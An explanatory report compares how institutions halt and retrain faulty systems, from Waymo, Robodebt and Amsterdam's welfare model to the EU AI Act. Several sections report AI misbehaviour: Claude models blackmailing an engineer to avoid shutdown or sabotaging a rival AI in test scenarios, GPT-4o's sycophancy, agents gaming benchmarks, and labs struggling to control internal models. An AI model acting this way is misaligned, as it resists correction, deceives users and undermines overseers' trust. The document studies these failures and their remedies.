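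In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, and a $20 million settlement followed. The state also decided to replace MiDAS, and Bridge Michigan reports that the state chose the consultancy Deloitte for a $78 million contract. The agency had already ordered the halt, so the courts did more to secure the reforms and compensate people than to stop the system.

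### Different faults, different remedies

Whether a human reviewer could help depended on what the decision required. A fraud finding in Michigan required proof that the claimant had meant to cheat, which wage records alone seldom show. An investigator could ask the claimant and the employer. Dutch officials had to establish whether a family had met every condition, and under the strict rule a family could lose its entire benefit over a small failure. More careful officials might have lost fewer documents, but they would also have found more missing signatures, so better case review could have increased the harm.

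The warnings also failed at different points. At the Dutch tax authority, managers ignored the lawyer who wrote the memo, and the regulator got a false answer. Judges accepted the strict rule when parents challenged it in court. In Michigan, the accusations of error were public within two years and the agency acted on them for future cases, but it was slow to consider what they implied for past ones. The agency may have been quicker to halt automatic findings partly because little depended on them. Without them, some real fraud would take longer to catch, but nobody would lose an income while staff took over the work.

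An early halt would not have achieved as much in the Netherlands either. If the management team had switched off the model in 2014, officials would have checked different families under the same repayment rule, and the fraud team would have continued its work. The team's managers could have stopped the group investigations, but they could not have overruled the Council of State on what the law required. Ending full repayment required either the court to change its mind or parliament, which was asking for stricter enforcement, to pass a new law.

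## Who can halt an AI system, and when they have done so

The Dutch managers could switch off a model but not the repayment rule. Anyone who relies on institutions to halt faulty systems therefore needs to know who may stop which part, and whether those people act in time. The EU's AI Act sets out in detail who may act. Halts in California, at OpenAI and in Australia give some idea of how quickly people with this power use it.

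### Powers under the EU's AI Act

The Act's main duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide whether people qualify for public benefits. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The imaginary benefits agency is the deployer, and the firm that supplied the model is the provider.

| Article | Who can act | What they can or must do | Applies from |
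|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The person assigned to oversee a system | Interrupt it with a stop button or something similar | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 20 | The provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | The deployer | Suspend a system that may be dangerous, and tell the provider and the regulator | December 2027 or August 2028 |
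| 79 | A national regulator | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall, and impose a ban if the company does not comply | August 2026 |
| 93 | The European Commission | Request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | August 2026 |

Article 14 provides for a stop button but contains no guidance on when to press it. Articles 20 and 26 make it a duty to stop or correct a system. A deployer must suspend a system once it has reason to think, even without proof, that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The gap in refusal rates between recent movers and everyone else would therefore arguably oblige the benefits agency to stop using its model.

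This duty is weak because the organisation that must suspend the system also judges whether there is a reason to. In the Robodebt case, that organisation would have been Human Services.

Regulators can act when a company does not. Under Article 79, a national authority that suspects a system is dangerous evaluates it. If the authority finds a breach of the Act, it gives the company at most 15 working days to correct the system or take it off the market. If the company does neither, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, Article 93 only lets the Commission make requests, but Article 101 lets it fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

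Most of these powers are not yet available. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

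The delay also weakens Article 79, although that article already applies. A regulator normally has to find a breach before it can order a correction, and few of the Act's rules apply to high-risk systems until the high-risk duties start. For now, regulators can use Article 79 mainly against practices that the Act bans and breaches of its transparency rules. The AI Act does not require an EU employer to suspend hiring software that seems to discriminate until December 2027, though discrimination and data protection law still apply.

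### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

California's regulators have used such powers. In 2026 they barred Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from the state's freeways, after the company had itself twice restricted freeway driving.

Waymo describes the earlier restrictions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. Five more did the same on 19 April. An internal safety committee began reviewing the incidents the next day, and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under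 way. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until Waymo could find and address the causes.

Passengers had noticed too. In *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, Barmann (2026) quotes a passenger who wrote that the car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police.

Waymo later said the incidents happened because the software sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway and sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks. The company's safety board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter of 17 June, describes the remedy as still under development and notes that Waymo was restricting freeway driving in the meantime. The halt came 20 days before the recall decision and protected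 road workers while engineers looked for a fix.

The recall, a software update, covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo told the regulator that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, but on 30 July Barmann still described the return to Bay Area freeways as a few days away.

The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to exclude freeways.

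The DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the cars had entered roadworks again "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", as ABC News reported in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the earlier incidents were those of 18 May. The DMV was therefore acting on a fault that had persisted after an attempted repair, which is stronger grounds for a halt than three cars in one closure would have been. Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they may return, and the DMV has set no date.

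California can halt part of a company's driverless service without halting all of it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), published in April, announced that the department could now limit where a company's driverless cars go, how many it runs, how fast they travel and in what weather they operate. The freeway ban looks like a use of this power. In an earlier and much broader halt, the driverless car company Cruise lost its permits both to carry the public and to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly. A regulator that can ban cars from one type of road has less reason to hesitate than one that must either shut a company down or do nothing.

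Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had opened freeways in only five of its 13 areas, and that its service on ordinary streets continued everywhere.

Waymo also reported two recalls to the federal regulator within days of the ban, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, writes that the recalls covered all 4,488 vehicles in the driverless fleet, and that the faults were entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

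The DMV imposed its ban even though Waymo's overall safety figures are good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's estimate that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the figures may not describe the cars now on the road. The figures also average across every kind of road, so a fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle closed freeway lanes badly, just as the benefits model decided most claims correctly but failed people who had recently moved.

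The ban could do some harm if passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway use a human driver instead, since Waymo's figures suggest that this would be riskier on an average journey. But those figures don't show which is riskier near roadworks. The DMV only had to decide whether these cars should use freeways while they had a known fault, not whether driverless cars are safer than people.

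### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI took about three days to start withdrawing a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then talking to. The company described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something impulsive. Users complained and shared examples over the weekend.

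Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about another day. ChatGPT remained available throughout.

Before OpenAI released the version it later withdrew, some of the expert testers who talked to the model thought that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test that specifically measured sycophancy. It went ahead because its automated tests had looked good and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

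Here, the aggregate evidence was misleading and the testers, who read individual conversations, were right. The trial measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so a larger trial would probably have given the same result more precisely. The testers could recognise a fault that nobody had thought to measure. OpenAI later said it would treat such behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was people's impressions. This would give testers' judgement of single outputs more influence over a decision about the whole system.

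### Penalties under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Unemployed Australians who receive benefits usually have to attend appointments and look for work. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, is a set of rules and software for penalising those who do not. People who repeatedly fail to comply can lose one or two weeks' payments and eventually have their payments cancelled.

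Carney describes how the employment department took ten months to pause automatic cancellations under this framework after it knew they were a problem. In an August 2025 report on the framework, the Commonwealth Ombudsman counted 964 people who lost their payments this way between April 2022 and July 2024. If the cancellations happened at a steady rate over those 27 months, about 360 of them came after the department knew of the problem.

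The department's delay was about a hundred times as long as OpenAI's, although this halt should have been easy. The department could pause cancellations alone and leave the rest of the framework running, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving. The pause did not create a queue, because people kept receiving their payments. The fault was easy to state, since the law required somebody to consider whether to cancel and the software did not allow for that.

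| Halt | Trigger | Who decided | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, May 2026 | Seven cars drove into Bay Area roadworks | The company's safety committee | One day | A software update and a return to freeways |
| California, November 2026 | Three cars drove into roadworks, and one tried to pass police | The state's DMV | Six days, or nearly six months from the May incidents | A freeway ban, and a wider pause by Waymo |
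| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Users complained about flattery | OpenAI | About three days | A return to the previous version |
| Targeted Compliance Framework, July 2024 | The department recognised that its software did not follow the law | The employment department | Ten months, or 27 from the first unlawful cancellations | A pause in cancellations |

### Investigation at AI developers

California could restrict Waymo's permit, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no similar permit that an American regulator could withdraw if one of them developed a dangerous model. The developers decide whether to stop training or using the model, and outsiders mostly try to influence that decision by investigating.

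In October 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they act on aims their developers did not intend. METR thought this was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Limited capability is only a temporary reassurance, because each new model may be more capable.

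METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose that, before reading the report, somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that the methods give a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. After a "low" verdict, the chance that the risk is high is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 8.6%.

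The verdict has barely changed the chance that the risk is high. If the methods missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same verdict would reduce that chance to about 1.2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an investigator has to ask what the methods would have found if the model had been dangerous. The benefits agency's audit failed for the same reason when the auditors agreed with the address rule.

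METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR examined what it received closely, but it has no legal power to demand more, and Anthropic can disagree with its findings and carry on. In the Robodebt case, the Australian Ombudsman had the legal powers to demand documents that METR lacks, but was reluctant to use them.

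An investigation's findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a document in which Google DeepMind argued that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. The argument relied partly on human oversight, but the reviewers found that the document did not specify who had authority to approve the model's actions, how staff should pass on concerns, or what the shutdown arrangements were. The company may have settled these matters internally, but outsiders could not check. In Waymo's case, anyone can read in the company's filing which committee restricted its cars and on what day.

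Some of the people best placed to judge the most advanced models work for the developers. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies doubted whether their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models much more capable than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop.

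The report does not establish how many employees hold these views or whether they are right. It does show that people inside the companies have noticed a possible reason to halt, which many institutions fail to do. The compliance officer Colleen Taylor and the Dutch tax lawyer Sandra Palmen also noticed one, but neither could stop anything. Managers at OpenAI and Anthropic have at least publicly acknowledged that they might slow down. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

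Employees have also been debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It could also put the model largely outside the authority of regulators whose powers concern the market. The Commission can request that a provider withdraw a general-purpose model from sale in the EU, but that does little about a model that was never sold.

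### Why some halts came quickly

Every halt that took days followed visible harm or an obvious risk of it. A passenger, a road worker or a police officer can see that a car shouldn't be driving through cones, and ChatGPT's users could tell that it was praising bad ideas. An Australian whose payments stopped knew about the loss but could not see that the software had skipped a step the law required. It was also obvious that seven Waymo cars in one set of roadworks were a problem with the fleet, because the cars run the same software. But when the benefits model refuses seven people who recently moved, each case looks like a dispute about one person's address.

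But visible harm did not stop Robodebt, which the department only partly paused after the outcry of January 2017. The people in charge had more to lose by stopping it than those in the other cases did.

Whether an organization halts a system therefore depends on what the organization itself would lose. Waymo could stop using freeways and still provide most of its service, and further incidents might have threatened its permits. OpenAI lost little by restoring an older version and could have lost customers by keeping the new one. The Robodebt officials would have lost the savings they had promised. The Australian employment department's ten-month delay is harder to explain, since it had no comparable savings target for cancellations. The affected people had little influence over the department, and no customer or regulator was pressing it to decide, which may explain the delay.

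A fallback makes halting an AI system less disruptive for everyone. OpenAI could return to the previous version of its model, Waymo's passengers could still ride on ordinary streets, and Michigan's unemployment agency had staff who could verify fraud accusations when it stopped automatic findings. The imaginary benefits agency has no adequate fallback. Institutions can prepare one in advance by keeping old versions ready to run or by designing a system so that they can switch off one function at a time.

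The evidence on independent decision-makers is mixed, because the quickest halts were decisions by the companies themselves. Waymo's committee acted within a day in May. The company also changed its operations on 20 April, the same day one of its empty cars encountered a flooded road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Company staff see the data first and don't have to request it from anyone, so a regulator will usually be slower.

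Independence made more difference to how long the halt lasted. In June, Waymo itself decided that its repair was good enough to resume freeway driving, and five months later its cars were in closed lanes again. In November, it had to convince the DMV. Independence also matters when the operator doesn't want to stop, as with Robodebt, where the government gave way only when it expected to lose in court. So an operator with good reasons of its own to avoid harm may not need an outsider to halt its system, but it may still need one to decide when to restart it.

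None of these institutions has published a number that triggered its halt, so the case for setting thresholds in advance rests mostly on argument. Gaube and colleagues include preset performance thresholds among the benchmarks overseers can use to monitor a system.

Without such a number, people tend to argue about whether each new incident is serious enough, and those who want to continue can always ask for another month of data. The rule for the Australian cancellations would not have needed a number. A standing instruction to pause any penalty whose legal basis was in serious doubt would have applied ten months earlier.

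California's new rules allow a nearly automatic halt in emergencies. According to the California DMV, local officials can declare an area off limits to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Nobody has to prove that the cars are at fault or weigh their safety record first. The rule works because leaving a few streets for a few hours causes little disruption. A similar rule would be much harder to write for a system that pays people's benefits.

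### The halts that never happened

These comparisons rest on a handful of cases, and the systems that were halted are not a representative sample of faulty systems. Suppose 100 systems have serious faults. In 20, the harm is easy to see, and institutions halt 15 of those within a week. In the other 80, the harm is hard to see, and institutions halt only four, after a year or more. A researcher who collected all 19 halts would find that 79% came within a week, but the collection would leave out the 81 faulty systems still running.

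The researcher would be right to suspect that visible harm matters, since institutions halted 75% of the systems where harm was visible and 5% of the others. Calculating these percentages requires a count of the systems that nobody stopped, as well as a record of the halts. Average delays are misleading for the same reason, because they leave out the slowest cases, where the system is still running.

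The late halts in the public record are unusual too. Robodebt, the Dutch scandal and Michigan's fraud system became famous because they harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people and led to inquiries or lawsuits. There would be much less public evidence of a smaller fault that an agency quietly corrected after two years, or of a mistaken halt that kept a good system out of use.

In the Australian case, the software cancelled payments unlawfully for about 17 months before the department recognised the problem. A survey of faulty systems taken during that time would not have included it.

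## Whether retraining repairs the fault

An institution may be able to stop a system but not fix it. Waymo's cars, for example, drove into closed freeway lanes again after a software update.

### Four remedies

After halting a faulty system, an institution can rewrite a rule, return to an earlier version, retrain the system, or abandon it.

To rewrite a rule, people must know which rule causes the fault and what the law or policy requires instead. When the rule is written down, as Robodebt's unlawful income averaging was, a lawyer may be able to work out both by reading it.

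Returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, requires the least knowledge, though people should check that the old version still suits current conditions. The imaginary benefits agency couldn't fix its model this way if every earlier version had also treated mismatched addresses as suspicious.

Retraining takes much more knowledge than halting the system, because nobody writes the new behaviour directly. People supply corrected examples or change the objective that training rewards, and the system infers a pattern. They must know what the right decisions would have been, and they need a way to check whether the system has learned the intended pattern or a different one that fits the same examples.

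People can abandon a system without understanding how it works, but they should know what will replace it and how well the replacement performs.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's city government retrained a model called Smart Check, tried it on real applicants for welfare benefits and then abandoned it. The city gave outsiders unusually good access to the evidence. Smart Check chose which applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. Caseworkers had previously made that choice. More than half of the investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of the cases.

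The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and left out nationality, gender and age. Since other characteristics can stand in for these, the city tested whether the model's mistakes affected some groups more than others.

Whether retraining repairs the fault depends on the measure. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, one of the three organisations, compares four measures for the first version of the model.

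| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and foreigners worse by the others. The city adopted the third measure because it wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly.

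Retraining could not have equalised all four measures unless the model never flagged anyone wrongly. The figures imply that staff judged 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others in this data to merit investigation. If a model were equally accurate for both groups and wrongly flagged 30% of the people who did not merit investigation, it would wrongly flag 16% of all Dutch applicants (0.30 × 53%) but only 12% of the others (0.30 × 40%). It would therefore fail the city's own test. Somebody has to make the political choice between the measures before retraining starts.

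### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly selecting Dutch nationals and women more often.

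To correct the model, the city gave some past investigations more weight than others. In an invented example, 40 of 100 Western applicants in the training data merited investigation, as did 60 of 100 non-Western applicants. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of 50 applicants who merited investigation. The remaining Western applicants count as 0.83 each and the remaining non-Western applicants as 1.25, which keeps each group's total at 100. A characteristic that is common among foreigners then becomes less useful to the model as a warning sign. The city adjusted its weights in the same directions.

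At first the repair seemed to work. On past applications, the new model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The Municipality of Amsterdam wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in a public register of algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost every sensitive characteristic and judged applications better than staff did. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the second measure had grown. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, had also grown.

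In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences.

| Who selected | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Gender wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Almost no difference | Men |
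| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also sent more people to investigators instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. It probably sent too many because its cut-off score suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city could easily have raised the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias much harder to explain.

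Chance may account for some of the reversal. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the difference would be about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, the difference would be about 2.1 standard errors. Either way, the city had no good reason to say the repair had worked. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

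The city had planned for three employees to handle each flagged application before anyone refused a benefit. Those employees might have rejected some of the wrong flags, but officials found the new bias by comparing groups across the whole pilot.

De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify. By the time he stopped it, the city had spent roughly €535,000. The city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

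Dropping the model was reasonable, since it flagged more people than the caseworkers did, was no more reliable at finding mistakes, and was biased in the same direction. But the decision put the caseworkers back in charge, and the city's own analysis had found them biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times.

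### How far a correction carries over

Amsterdam could at least list the characteristics its model used. Developers of large language models understand much less about how their systems work. Several have studied whether retraining changes behaviour in situations the training did not include.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to repair a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a competing AI's work. The researchers traced this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas in the tests the models acted on their own with software tools.

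The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios like the tests, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also gave good ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this text reduced it to about 1%. The researchers then got the same improvement from a data set one twenty-eighth of that size, in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma.

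In a separate automated audit of the models' behaviour, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour, whereas the model trained on giving advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had also used test-like scenarios to train its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like scenarios makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

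Some retraining therefore carries over well, but developers cannot count on it. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, now prioritises finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

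Removing bad examples from the training data can fail too. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that was prone to blackmail in a similar test and to confusion about the date. Developers often train a model on answers that another model, the teacher, has written. Dropping some small sets of prompts from the training data did not remove these two faults, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. Engels and Nanda still don't know what in the remaining data passes the faults on. If the benefits agency's model behaved the same way, deleting the old fraud cases that involved mismatched addresses might not be enough.

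The same correction can also affect two systems differently. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that models given identical final training could adopt different values, depending on documents used earlier in their training. A repair may also only hide the fault. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity and concluded that most of them seemed to leave the knowledge in place.

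### Tests that played no part in the repair

People who repair a system usually try several changes and keep the one with the best score, which makes that score too optimistic. Suppose the benefits agency retrains its model 20 times without improving it, and every version still gets 15% of decisions wrong. If the agency tests each version on 400 cases and the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best one will get only about 11.7% of its test cases wrong. On 400 new cases, the same version would get 15% wrong on average.

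Testing the retrained model on fresh cases is not enough if retraining improved only what the agency chose to measure. Of the agency's 400 recent movers, 40 are ineligible, so a perfect model would refuse 10% of the movers. A retrained model could also reach 10% by refusing 30 eligible people with new phone numbers and only 10 of the ineligible people. If the agency had retrained the model to close the gap in refusal rates, it would see the gap disappear. To discover the new fault, it would have to check whether the people the model refused were eligible.

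In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept their tests separate in this way. They had AI agents search for ways to retrain small models to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and made-up claims. For each fault, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The researchers chose among the leading methods using another benchmark hidden from the agents. They then ran an audit that they had not used to develop or choose the methods.

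For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark, and the chosen methods also reduced the fault in almost every version of the audit. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers, who could not test and refine their ideas as the agents did, closed 20%. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

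This is good evidence that developers can train away some faults once they know how to measure them. But the repairs also lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them, and the check meant to protect the models' abilities could miss a drop of about 11 points. Chen and colleagues also point out that the agents can do nothing about a fault that has no benchmark. Their monitoring caught the agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

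In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults, not far below the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the model's score on that audit, so this is weaker evidence that the repair would hold elsewhere.

It also helps if outsiders choose the tests. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records with Lighthouse Reports, so the reporters sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The reporters found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not looked for. But they had to trust the city's figures, and when the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its own results.

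### Faults outside the model

Even a perfectly fair Smart Check would have sent people to the same investigators under the same law. The city told the reporters that the national welfare system "obliges municipalities to punish". In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, an advisory group that includes benefit recipients, had asked it to drop the project, arguing that using the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better training data would not have answered that objection. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

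When the fault lies in a harsh rule, such as the Dutch repayment rule, retraining can make the problem worse, because a model that gets better at finding violations exposes more people to the rule.

### Repair depends on case review

The argument that overseeing a whole system is easier than reviewing single decisions is strongest for halting, because auditors who misjudge many individual files can still notice that errors have risen. The argument is much weaker for retraining on corrected decisions, which requires a right answer for each example, and those answers often come from people judging one case at a time.

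If the benefits agency reversed every decision that its weak auditors flagged and retrained the faulty model on the results, about 13% of the training examples would still be wrong. Amsterdam had the same difficulty with Smart Check, which learned from the judgements of city staff. The city admitted that their labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

The agency could get more reliable training examples by having better-qualified staff spend longer on each file, but it would get fewer of them. Meanwhile, its model would be off and the queue of claimants would grow. If the retrained model failed an independent test, the agency would have to choose between using a model it knew to be faulty and extending the halt.
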